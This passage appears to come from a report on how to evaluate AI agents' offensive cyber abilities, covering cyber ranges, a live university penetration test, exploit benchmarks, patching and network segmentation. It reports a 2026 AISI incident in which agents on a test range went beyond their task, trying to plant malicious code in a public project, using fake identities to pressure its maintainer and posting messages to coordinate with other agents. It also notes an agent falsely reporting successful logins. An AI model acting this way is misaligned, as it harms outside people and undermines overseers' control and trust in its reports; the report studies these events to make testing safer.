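Results also varied a good deal between runs. GPT-5.5 found 31 different web vulnerabilities in three attempts, but 14 of them turned up in only one attempt. In one range, it failed to break into a server using a standard hacking toolkit, then succeeded in another run by writing its own exploit. A single run would have given a poor estimate of its ability. Evaluators should report both the average over several runs and the share of targets the model beat at least once, because a real attacker can often try again.

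Time limits can also distort range scores. Liu and colleagues stopped every run after two hours. On the internal networks, GPT-5.5's runs averaged 85 minutes and GLM-5.1's averaged 111, so the limit probably cut many attempts short. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A two-hour limit would have turned all 12 of the model's successes there into failures.

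That run cost only about $50 in computing power, but experts had spent five months building the range. Faisal reports that AISI expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for some time, but the models solved it the first time AISI tested them. An evaluator planning a new range should therefore make the range's defences easy to strengthen, so that the work isn't wasted when a model solves the first version.

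Even a good range simplifies the organisations it represents. Irregular acknowledges that simulations cannot fully copy the complexity, defences or human behaviour of working organisations. Comparisons with human performance are often weak too. For example, AISI's figure of 20 hours for a person to complete The Last Ones is an estimate.

### AI agents on a live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using a real network and real professionals. Ten professionals and several AI agents carried out a penetration test, an authorised search for weaknesses an attacker could use, on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. All of them started with a student-level account and the same kind of attacking machine. The professionals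 received $2,000 each and worked for up to 10 hours over four days.

The researchers also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents and a separate module checks their findings. They scored each valid finding for severity and technical difficulty. One version of ARTEMIS, which combined models from several companies, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. Another version, which used only GPT-5, came seventh and beat five. The professional who came first had a head start, having explored the network before receiving the test machine.

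The paper's abstract compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 an hour for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

The study also compares CTF scores with performance on a live network, which is rare. On Cybench, a public set of CTFs, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with an older scaffold called CyAgent. On the university network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. The gap between the scaffolds was much larger on the live network, where an agent had to keep track of thousands of machines for hours. Each combination ran only once there, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

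Live systems also have no flag to confirm that an attack succeeded. ARTEMIS sometimes reported that it had logged in when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Only 55% of the GPT-5 version's submissions were valid, while eight of the ten professionals had no invalid submissions. Agents had trouble with graphical interfaces too, and missed a serious weakness that 80% of the professionals found by using one.

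#### What the security staff did

The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month, set deadlines for fixing them and ran firewalls on individual machines. Its more sensitive systems also had to have intrusion detection, endpoint protection and central logging. However, the IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have stopped.

The study therefore tested the university's patching, hardening and network layout, but not its response to attacks. Lin and colleagues list the absence of authentic defensive conditions as a limitation. In this respect, conditions were similar to those at the government organisation in CISA's 2026 exercises, where the tools raised alerts and nobody acted on them. The result doesn't show that an AI agent could get past a university that was defending itself.

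The lack of a defensive response may also have affected the ranking. ARTEMIS ran up to eight agents at once, which probably made more noise than one person working carefully. Neither was penalised for noise, so professionals gained nothing from knowing how to stay hidden. The rules also banned phishing, which CISA's team used to get into all three of the organisations described earlier.

If evaluators can't let staff block an attack, staff could instead record each action they would have stopped. The evaluators could then report each participant's score up to the first such action alongside the final score. Comparing the two would give a rough estimate of how much the participant's success depended on staff not intervening. The estimate would be rough because a blocked attacker can change tactics.

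The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind those of late 2026, but nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions because the university has fixed the weaknesses that the participants found. A newer model would face a different network, so an evaluator couldn't tell how much of any change in the score came from the model. Lin and colleagues plan to build copies of the environment that others can run, which would turn it into a range.

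To protect the university's users, the researchers had someone watch every agent session, ready to stop the program, shut down the machine or cut its connection. No agent went outside the permitted systems. Later events showed that evaluators can't rely on more capable models to stay within their limits, even when the target is only a simulation.

### The July 2026 incident at AISI

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents working on a cyber range had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. In 10 of AISI's 122 runs with seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

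In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' misuse classifiers. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it couldn't solve the range without going beyond the intended task, but some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

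The incident also made the test a less valid measurement. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these, so their runs were no longer independent. Resetting the range could not have prevented this, because the material was on the open internet.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), AISI announced that it had made three changes and could resume most of its evaluation work. Staff must now justify internet access, which used to be granted by default. AISI also monitors evaluations as they run, so that it can flag or block actions outside the task, and it has redesigned its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. The plans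 in its incident report included checking that each task can be solved by the intended route.

Others have become more cautious too. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports a similar restriction on training in October. In November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. This warning is especially relevant to capability tests, because evaluators often turn the safeguards off. The guidance also recommends short-lived credentials and practising emergency shutdowns.

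### What offline tests lose

AISI had a good reason for allowing internet access. OpenAI explained in its account of the incident that this let agents find their own tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. An agent without internet access can't download a program it turns out to need, read a manual for unfamiliar equipment, look up a flaw that became public after its training ended, or write to an employee or a supplier.

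How much a lack of internet access affects the result depends on the target. For common software with old flaws, a model's training data and a standard set of security tools may be enough. Internet access is likely to matter more on a network with unusual products or recently published flaws. If a model fails offline, the evaluator should therefore report that it had no internet access, because the same model might succeed with a search engine.

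Evaluators can replace part of what they remove by giving agents a stored copy of software libraries, manuals and vulnerability databases, frozen on a stated date. This also makes runs easier to compare, since every agent has the same information. Simulated people can replace some outside contacts. Irregular's scenarios, for example, include employees with different levels of security awareness who respond to manipulation attempts. None of this guarantees containment, as OpenAI learned when its agents reached Hugging Face.

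Evaluators can also let agents request outside files and have a person review each request. This is slow, but it produces a record of what the agent lacked. If a failed run includes ten refused requests for the same manual, the evaluator can add the manual to the stored copy and run the test again.

### Matching the format to the claim

A good rule is to use the cheapest format that includes everything in the claim. "This model can exploit a known flaw in a web server" involves one skill and one machine, so a CTF is enough. A CTF can also support some claims of inability. If a model can't perform a step that every route to the goal requires, even with hints and a large budget, there is little reason to build a network around that step.

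Testing a claim such as "this model can take over a small company's network without human help" requires a range with defences like those of such companies. Ranges are also best for comparisons, such as whether a new model is better than an old one or how much endpoint protection lowers the success rate, because the evaluator can run the same attack many times while changing only the model or the defence. If the claim involves defenders responding to the attack, the range needs active defenders. Attack-and-defence contests are another way to include them.

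The claim that a model could get past the staff of a large hospital depends on the habits of real people, so only an exercise at such a hospital can test it directly. Most of the staff must not know about the exercise, and they must be free to respond as usual. After the incidents of summer 2026, it would be hard to justify letting an autonomous agent run unsupervised on systems that keep patients alive, so a person would have to approve each of its actions. This would slow the agent down and might make it look less capable than it is.

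A safer approach combines two formats. Human professionals attack the hospital under the usual safeguards, and the evaluator builds a range that copies its defences. Other professionals of similar skill then attack the range. If they succeed much more often there than the first group did at the hospital, the range is too easy and the evaluator should correct it before testing any model. If the two groups do about equally well, the evaluator has some reason to believe that a model's score on the range also applies to the hospital.

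## Setting the patch level and software hardening

In any of these formats, an evaluator has to decide how up to date the software should be and which built-in protections to leave on. These settings largely determine which ability the test measures.

### Four states of software

| State of the software | What a model must do to break in through a software flaw |
|---|---|
| Deliberately vulnerable, with flaws that have published exploits | Recognise the flaw and run the published exploit |
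| Months behind on patches | Run a published exploit, or write one for a known flaw that has none |
| Fully patched on a stated date | Find a new flaw and write an exploit for it |
| Fully patched, with exploit mitigations on | Find a new flaw and write an exploit that also gets past the mitigations |

Exploit mitigations make a software flaw harder to exploit without removing it. For example, address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts a program's code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who can corrupt the memory doesn't know which addresses to target. A sandbox confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over gains little access to the rest of the machine. Modern operating systems and browsers enable many of these protections by default, so a fully patched system without them represents few real organisations.

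An evaluator should report patching and mitigations as separate settings, because a machine can be a year behind on patches and still have every mitigation enabled.

Software that is months behind on patches usually has some flaws with published exploits and some without. A model will probably use a published exploit if it can, so its success doesn't show that it can write one. To test that, the evaluator should patch every flaw that has a published exploit and leave open one that doesn't. A default password would also let a model into a fully patched server without an exploit. The evaluator should read the record of each successful run to see which ability the model used.

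### Patching as a race

When a software maker releases a patch, defenders start installing it and attackers start working out what it fixes. The damage depends on how many machines are still unpatched when a working exploit is ready. In the simplest model, a fixed fraction of the remaining machines gets the patch each day, and the share still exposed after *t* days is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the half-life, the time it takes to patch half of the machines. If the half-life is 30 days, an exploit that takes 30 days to write meets 50% of machines still exposed. One that is ready after a day meets 98%. Faster exploit writing can therefore nearly double the number of targets even if defenders patch as quickly as before.

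Current data suggest that 30 days is too optimistic. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) draws on more than a billion patching records from the security company Qualys, covering flaws on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited (Abbasi, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). According to Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026), the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of listed flaws that organisations had fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%.

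These two results don't fit a single half-life. If half of the remaining unpatched machines got the patch every 43 days, fewer than 1% would still be exposed after a year, yet organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws. The median may cover only flaws that were eventually fixed, which would make patching look faster than it is, just as averages that leave out undetected intrusions make detection look faster. The 26% may also exclude any flaw that remained on even one machine. The last column below assumes that 74% of machines never get the patch and the rest have a 43-day half-life. This is pessimistic, because an organisation that hasn't fully fixed a flaw may still have patched most of its machines.

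| Exploit ready after | Exposed, 30-day half-life | Exposed, 43-day half-life | Exposed, if 74% never get the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 98% | More than 99% |
| 7 days | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| 30 days | 50% | 62% | 90% |
| 90 days | 13% | 23% | 80% |
| 1 year | Less than 1% | Less than 1% | 74% |

The columns barely differ on the first day but differ greatly after a year, so the choice of model matters much more for attackers who rely on old exploits than for those who write new ones within hours.

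The exponential model has other faults. Many organisations patch on a monthly cycle, so exposure falls in steps. Laptops that update automatically may be safe within days, while a factory controller that operators avoid restarting may stay exposed for years. Before a patch exists, every machine with the flaw is exposed.

The model also estimates exposure per machine, although an attacker often needs only one vulnerable machine. Suppose an organisation has ten internet-facing servers with the same flaw, and each has a 23% chance of still being unpatched after 90 days. If those chances were independent, there would be a 93% chance that at least one server was unpatched. The true figure is probably lower because one team usually patches all ten, but it could still be far above 23%.

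A range that represents a typical large organisation should therefore have a mixture of patch levels, with most machines a few weeks behind and a few forgotten entirely. If every machine had the same patch date, the range would leave out weaknesses like the unpatched web server that CISA's team used to first enter the federal agency in 2023.

### Benchmarks for writing exploits

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 test whether models can write exploits for known flaws. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the kernel, or core, of Linux. An agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to write an exploit that runs code without permission and retrieves a hidden flag. A second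 AI agent checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

The main test ran with the mitigations switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated each model's successful tasks with them on.

| Model | Flaws exploited, mitigations off | Of those, exploited with mitigations on | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
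| Four other models combined | 38 | 0 | 0% |

With the mitigations on, most of the successes disappeared and the differences between models grew. Mythos Preview exploited about three times as many flaws as GPT-5.4 with the mitigations off, and 15 times as many with them on.

The comparison probably overstates how much the mitigations helped. Success depends partly on luck, so some of the original 157 exploits would likely have failed on a second try even with the mitigations still off. Rerunning the same tasks that way would show how many. The repeat also left out flaws that a model had failed to exploit the first time, and it might have exploited a few of those on another attempt.

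In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object to switching off mitigations that real products use, because doing so changes the ability being measured. Their benchmark has 41 known V8 flaws in standard release builds with every deployed mitigation on. The agent gets a description of the flaw and the patch, and has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool call. Limiting turns avoids penalising a model for its provider's slow servers or expensive tokens.

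ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, using an automatic checker for 16 achievements that range from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the engine, to running arbitrary code. The eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code and often caused crashes, but only GPT-5.5 ran arbitrary code, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's coding tool. Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. A benchmark that counted crashes as successes would have hidden most of this difference.

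Switching mitigations on and off shows how much protection they add, but an evaluator who wants to know what a model could do to up-to-date browsers should use the result with them on.

The choice of flaws also matters. With mitigations on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 flaws (9%), compared with 44% on ExploitBench. One likely reason is that Lee and Brumley chose flaws for ExploitBench that experts knew or strongly suspected were exploitable, while many of ExploitGym's may not be. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 60–70% of its full set allows an attacker to run code when mitigations are off, so even a perfect model would score well below 100%.

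ExploitGym also shows how quickly an attacker might have a working exploit in the race against patching. GPT-5.5's successful runs took 50 minutes and cost about $23 on average, or about $260 per working exploit when failed runs are included. By the estimates above, almost nobody would have installed a patch within an hour. However, the model started with an input that triggered the flaw, had no mitigations to get past, and still failed on most of the flaws.

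### Newer scores and remembered flaws

Scores had risen sharply by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports ExploitBench scores of 100% for Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On ExploitGym, it reports 42.4% for Astra, 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 30.3% for Sol. OpenAI ran its models on a revised set of 869 flaws and limited their tokens instead of their time, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the results from May.

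OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the perfect score may be inflated because Astra may have learned about the flaws during training. In one task that the benchmark counted as a success, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered.

To reduce the role of memorization, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, and Sol scored 5.5%. While working on it, Astra also found and used two zero-days.

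Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%. The original score pools five attempts at each flaw and gives partial credit, whereas OpenAI describes the new results as rates of running arbitrary code. If 39% is the success rate of a single attempt, and every flaw is equally hard, five attempts would produce at least one success on about 92% of the flaws. Real successes cluster on the easier flaws, so the pooled figure would be lower, but the difference in scoring could still account for much of the gap. To measure the effect of memory, an evaluator should score old and new flaws the same way and choose flaws of similar difficulty.

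### Exploiting flaws and finding them

A model that writes excellent exploits for known flaws may be no better than its predecessors at finding new ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats the two abilities separately in its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

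The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities made public at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and organisations that search much harder will find more flaws even with the same tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched.

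Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its clearest advantages over them were that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. To find out whether a new model is better at finding flaws, an evaluator should give it and an older model the same patched software and the same budget.

OpenAI later ran two tests that come closer to such a comparison. SEC-bench Pro contains 183 flaws that researchers had already confirmed in two browser engines, and Astra scored 85.4% on it to Sol's 79.1%. Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges, and all but one of their flaws were unknown to the public. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. The gap may have been much smaller on SEC-bench Pro because Sol had memorized some of the flaws in it. But Sandbox Bench also requires a working exploit, so Sol may have found some flaws there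 that it couldn't exploit.

Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. Some challenges require finding a new flaw, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one, so the totals don't separate the two abilities.

### How a patch date ages

A system that was fully patched in March may have dozens of known flaws by September. A model tested in March would have needed a zero-day to get in through the software, but one tested in September could use a flaw that has since become public. Its training data may also describe the flaw, in which case cutting off its internet access won't stop it from using that information. The later model could therefore score higher without being any better at finding flaws.

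A patch date becomes outdated sooner when people find flaws faster. If disclosures stayed at the rate Epoch AI found for May, a range built from those organisations' products would gain as many serious known flaws in one month as it would have in about three and a half months of 2025. Zero Energy's patch baseline, for example, was at least three months old when AISI published its results in December.

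How much this matters depends on the reference defender. Many organisations leave known flaws unpatched for months, so an ageing range may represent them quite well. It would poorly represent a bank that installs patches within days, so a model's success on the range would be weak evidence that it could break into the bank through its software.

Updating the range before every test would solve this problem but make it harder to compare models, because each would be tested on different software. Lee and Brumley fixed every component of ExploitBench to a single date so that other researchers could rebuild the same targets years later. Evaluators can keep one frozen copy of a range for comparing models and another that they update shortly before each test. Running an older model on both copies would show how much the updates affect the score.

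Evaluators should also record when each flaw a model used became public. If that was before the patch date, the range wasn't fully patched. If it was between the patch date and the test, the model used a known flaw that a defender who patches quickly might have fixed. If the flaw still isn't public, the evaluator should report it to the software's maker.

### When a test leaves out protections

A range can also be too weak because its platform can't run a protection that real systems have, as happened with Credential Guard in Zero Energy. Sometimes the testers use the wrong version of a program. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit new flaws in a widely used browser. Experts supervised but were not allowed to offer ideas. The model produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some mitigations in the public release. They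 asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

In that case the missing mitigations affected how long the attack took, but not whether it worked. They can matter much more for a weaker model. Wang and colleagues describe a V8 exploit by GPT-5.4 that stopped working once they restored the standard defences. In ExploitGym, 29% of the best model's successes remained with mitigations on, and none of the weakest model's did. Evaluators therefore can't correct for a missing protection by reducing every model's score by the same percentage.

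An evaluator who has to leave out a protection should check whether it would have blocked the route the model took. If it would not have, the success still counts. Otherwise, the evaluator can repeat the relevant step on a machine that supports the protection, such as a physical computer instead of a virtual one. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should claim only that the model can beat systems without that protection.

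## Setting network controls, segmentation and starting access

Attackers who take over one machine, through a software flaw or a stolen password, seldom get everything they want from it. The remaining work depends on how the owners divided the network and where the attack began. An evaluator decides both when building a cyber range.

### How a divided network lengthens an attack

On a flat network, any machine can connect to any other. A segmented network is divided into zones, and an attacker who wants to leave one has to find a permitted connection and then gain control of a machine or account that is allowed to use it. Each boundary between the machine where the attacker starts and the goal adds at least one such stage.

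Accounts need boundaries as well. Many companies manage Windows accounts with Active Directory, Microsoft software that groups users and machines into domains. One or more domains make up a forest. Domains in the same forest trust each other's accounts automatically, so an attacker who takes over one has a good chance of reaching the rest. Separate forests accept each other's accounts only if an administrator sets up a trust between them, and that trust can be one-way. For example, a company could let researchers read corporate email with their research accounts without letting corporate accounts open research files.

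Administrators' accounts are the most valuable to an attacker. An administrator who uses one account for everything types its password into the same laptop they use to open email attachments. A second account, used only for administrative work and only from a dedicated workstation, keeps the administrative password off ordinary machines. An attacker who takes over an ordinary laptop then gets only one employee's permissions and has to find another way to gain administrator access.

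Without these controls, an attack can be very short. *Pentest story* (Giagkoudakis, 2025) describes a penetration test in which a simple misconfiguration and excessive privileges took the tester from no access to control of the whole domain. The account comes from PwC, which advises companies on security, but CISA's 2023 exercise at the federal agency followed much the same course once the red team found administrators' passwords in an unprotected file.

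The chance that an attacker crosses every boundary is

P(cross 1st) × P(cross 2nd | crossed 1st) × P(cross 3rd | crossed 1st and 2nd) × …

With three boundaries and a 50% chance at each, the attacker reaches the goal 12.5% of the time. But if one stolen password opens all three, an attacker who crosses the first can cross the rest, and the chance rises to 50%. The number of zones therefore matters less than whether they share a weakness. Two forests with no formal trust between them may still have the same administrator, the same backup server or the same password on an old account.

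An evaluator should draw the network with every permitted crossing between zones marked, list which accounts have administrative rights in which zones, and give the direction of each trust relationship. The drawing should also include shared services and staff. If a test description mentions only "a segmented network", a reader cannot tell the 12.5% case from the 50% case.

Segmentation also slows attackers down, which helps only if defenders use the extra time to respond. In a range where nobody responds, an extra boundary that takes a model six hours to cross only adds to the attack's duration and token use. Such a range will understate the value of segmentation to an organisation with a good security team.

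### Where the attack begins

Security firms have long sold tests that begin inside the client's network. Strobes' *assumed breach assessment explained* compares these with full red-team exercises, which start from outside with no access. Tests that begin inside are faster, cheaper and easier to repeat, but by design they don't test whether an attacker can get in.

| Starting access | What the attacker no longer has to do | Example |
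|---|---|---|
| Outside, no credentials | Nothing; the attacker does everything | CISA's first attempt at the water utility |
| Connected to the internal network, no credentials | Get past the outer defences | Zero Energy, because of the router error |
| Control of one ordinary machine inside | Get past the outer defences and take over a first machine | The Last Ones; CISA's second attempt at the utility |
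| An ordinary user's working login | Get past the outer defences and obtain a first password | The university network test by Lin and colleagues |

An attack from outside succeeds with probability

P(gets in) × P(reaches the goal | got in)

and an inside start measures only the second factor. A model that always reaches the goal from inside but gets in only 10% of the time will succeed in 10% of its attacks from outside.

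Whether that 10% is reassuring depends on the attacker. A hostile state that wants one particular bank has a 10% chance on each attempt. A criminal group that would accept any of 20 similar firms has about an 88% chance of succeeding against at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰), if the attempts are independent. The inside result therefore matters more for organisations that attackers choose more or less at random. For a specific, well-guarded target, the outer defences may determine whether the attack succeeds, as they did for CISA's water utility until insiders let the team back in.

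Evaluators have good reasons to start a model inside the network. Getting in often depends on deceiving an employee, which a range without people can't reproduce. An inside start also accurately represents some real attackers, who begin inside because they are employees or contractors or because they bought a stolen login. Finally, it saves tokens for the part of the attack that the evaluator wants to study.

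Most AI ranges don't serve the usual purpose of an assumed-breach test. According to Strobes, these tests focus on detection, response and how far the damage spreads. AISI's first two ranges started the attacker inside the network but had no detection or response, so they could test only how far the damage spreads.

### The Last Ones

AISI built The Last Ones as a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. *Open AI GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Cyber Hacking* describes the layout as four subnets (separate sections of a network) with roughly twenty machines and more than one Active Directory forest. The model starts on a machine where it has no special permissions and no credentials.

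This network was divided but still weak, because AISI had planted a path that crossed every division. A planted path makes a range easier, but it also helps measurement, because the designers know that a solution exists and that a model that fails has missed it.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs account for 96 steps, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or roughly 18 each. Mythos Preview's failed runs therefore ended only slightly later than the average Opus 4.6 run. This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, since it sets that model's seven worst runs against all of Opus 4.6's, but it suggests that much of the gap between the two models came from the complete runs.

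AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports higher later results. The table also includes GPT-5.5's first result, from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Model | The Last Ones, completed | Cooling Tower, completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
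| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs per model are too few to rank these models precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as 3 out of 10 against 6 out of 10 would turn up by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which is better evidence that it had improved, because no model had done so before.

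Comparisons with people are even less certain. AISI has estimated that The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours, but elsewhere it put the figure at 14. A claim about how many times faster a model is than a person can therefore change by more than 40%, depending on which estimate the writer uses.

### Cooling Tower

Help Net Security describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It has fewer than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, yet it took longer to solve. Designers decide what counts as a step, and one step may be a quick search or a day's work, so an evaluator can't compare the difficulty of two ranges by counting their steps.

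To complete the range a model has to get through an office network before it reaches the industrial equipment:

P(completes the range) = P(gets through the office network) × P(completes the industrial part | got through)

The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network, so the first factor was zero and its runs contained no information about the second factor.

The evaluator can solve this problem by starting some runs at the entrance to the office network and others just inside the industrial zone. The second group measures industrial skill directly, and comparing the two groups shows how much protection the office network gives. Without the second group, the evaluator can still report how many attempts reached the industrial part. The newer Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts, so it completed the industrial part in at least 30% of the runs that got that far.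 The share is higher if some of its failures happened in the office network.

An operator of a power plant or a waterworks would want the two numbers separately, because the boundary between office and industrial systems is often the defence it relies on most. At the water utility in CISA's exercise, defenders caught the red team at that boundary.

### Zero Energy

After its April tests, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. One of them, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC reviewed its security architecture, as Zorz reports. The range splits its accounts among three separate forests, for corporate, management and research systems.

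AISI calls the network "threat-modelled", meaning that the designers worked out how an attacker might proceed and chose defences accordingly. They did not deliberately create an attack path for the models to find. Each model started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, without a login to any domain. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain but gave it no hints about how to do so.

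Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

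Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an infrastructure fault cut short. Leaving that run out is reasonable, because the fault had nothing to do with the model or the defences.

Both Astra models succeeded in every run, so their success rates don't distinguish them, though a dozen runs are too few to show that either would always succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, and cost about 40% as much. The difference in time matters to defenders because a security team that checks its alerts once a day would have had at least one chance to notice a typical GPT-6 Astra run before it finished, but might have had none during a GPT-6.2 Astra run.

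The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI allowed for each attempt at The Last Ones in April. So at least half of its successes on the harder range would have fitted within the older budget. This comparison is rough because different models divide text into tokens differently, but a bigger token budget doesn't explain most of the progress since spring.

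Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the services they faced, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. That may be partly because the earlier ranges never required it, since a model that can follow a planted path has little need to do original research.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are easier to interpret because the Astra models succeeded. On a range with no planted path, nobody knows in advance whether a solution exists. If all three models had failed, AISI could not have said whether they lacked ability or the network had no way through. The Astra runs proved that a path existed. Even so, Thesis9 notes AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

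It is impossible to tell how much of the difficulty came from the three forests, because Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones in its layout, software settings, endpoint protection and lack of a planted path. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder but can't quantify the difference. To isolate the effect of segmentation, an evaluator would have to run the same model on flat and segmented versions of the same range, with everything else unchanged.

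### How Zero Energy differs from a real network

AISI lists many ways the test differed from what an attacker would face at a real company. Some made the models' task easier, some made it harder, and several could have had either effect.

| Departure | Probable effect on the models' chances |
|---|---|
| Router error gave access to internal systems | Raised them |
| Windows protections switched off | Raised them, if the route depended on what they protect |
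| Patches at least ten weeks old | Raised them, perhaps only slightly |
| No security team | Raised them |
| No cloud services | Ambiguous |
| No real users | Ambiguous, but probably lowered them |
| Small network without old systems | Ambiguous |
| No internet access | Lowered them |

Which rows matter depends on the model. The Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so the departures that made the range harder can only have slowed them down. Their result is open to doubt because other departures made the range easier. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with a head start and no security team, which strengthens the evidence that it was less able. Only the departures that made the range harder could offer another explanation for its failure.

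#### The router error

AISI meant the models to start outside the network, but a router error exposed systems that included the domain controllers, the servers that run each domain. The models still had no credentials, but AISI says they effectively began from a position of assumed compromise.

That description may understate the effect. An attacker with an ordinary foothold controls one machine, which can reach only a few others on a well-segmented network. Starting with access to domain controllers could have let the models skip some of the internal boundaries as well as the outer ones. If so, Zero Energy's careful layout hindered the models less than its design suggests, and starting from an ordinary foothold might be harder.

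Real companies often make mistakes like this, as Giagkoudakis's penetration test illustrates, so the result is relevant to any company with a similar fault. But AISI set out to test a carefully designed network, and the network the models faced had a serious flaw.

The NCSC had reviewed the architecture and experienced specialists had helped with the construction. A design review can't catch errors made while building the network. Before the first run, evaluators should therefore test which parts of the network the model can reach from its starting machine, and compare the result with the plan. They should repeat the check after the last run, in case something changed during the runs.

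#### Windows protections and patches

In the range, AISI switched off virtualization-based security, the group of Windows features that includes Credential Guard. These features keep certain secrets away from the rest of the operating system even when an attacker controls it. Their absence matters only for runs in which the model relied on such a secret.

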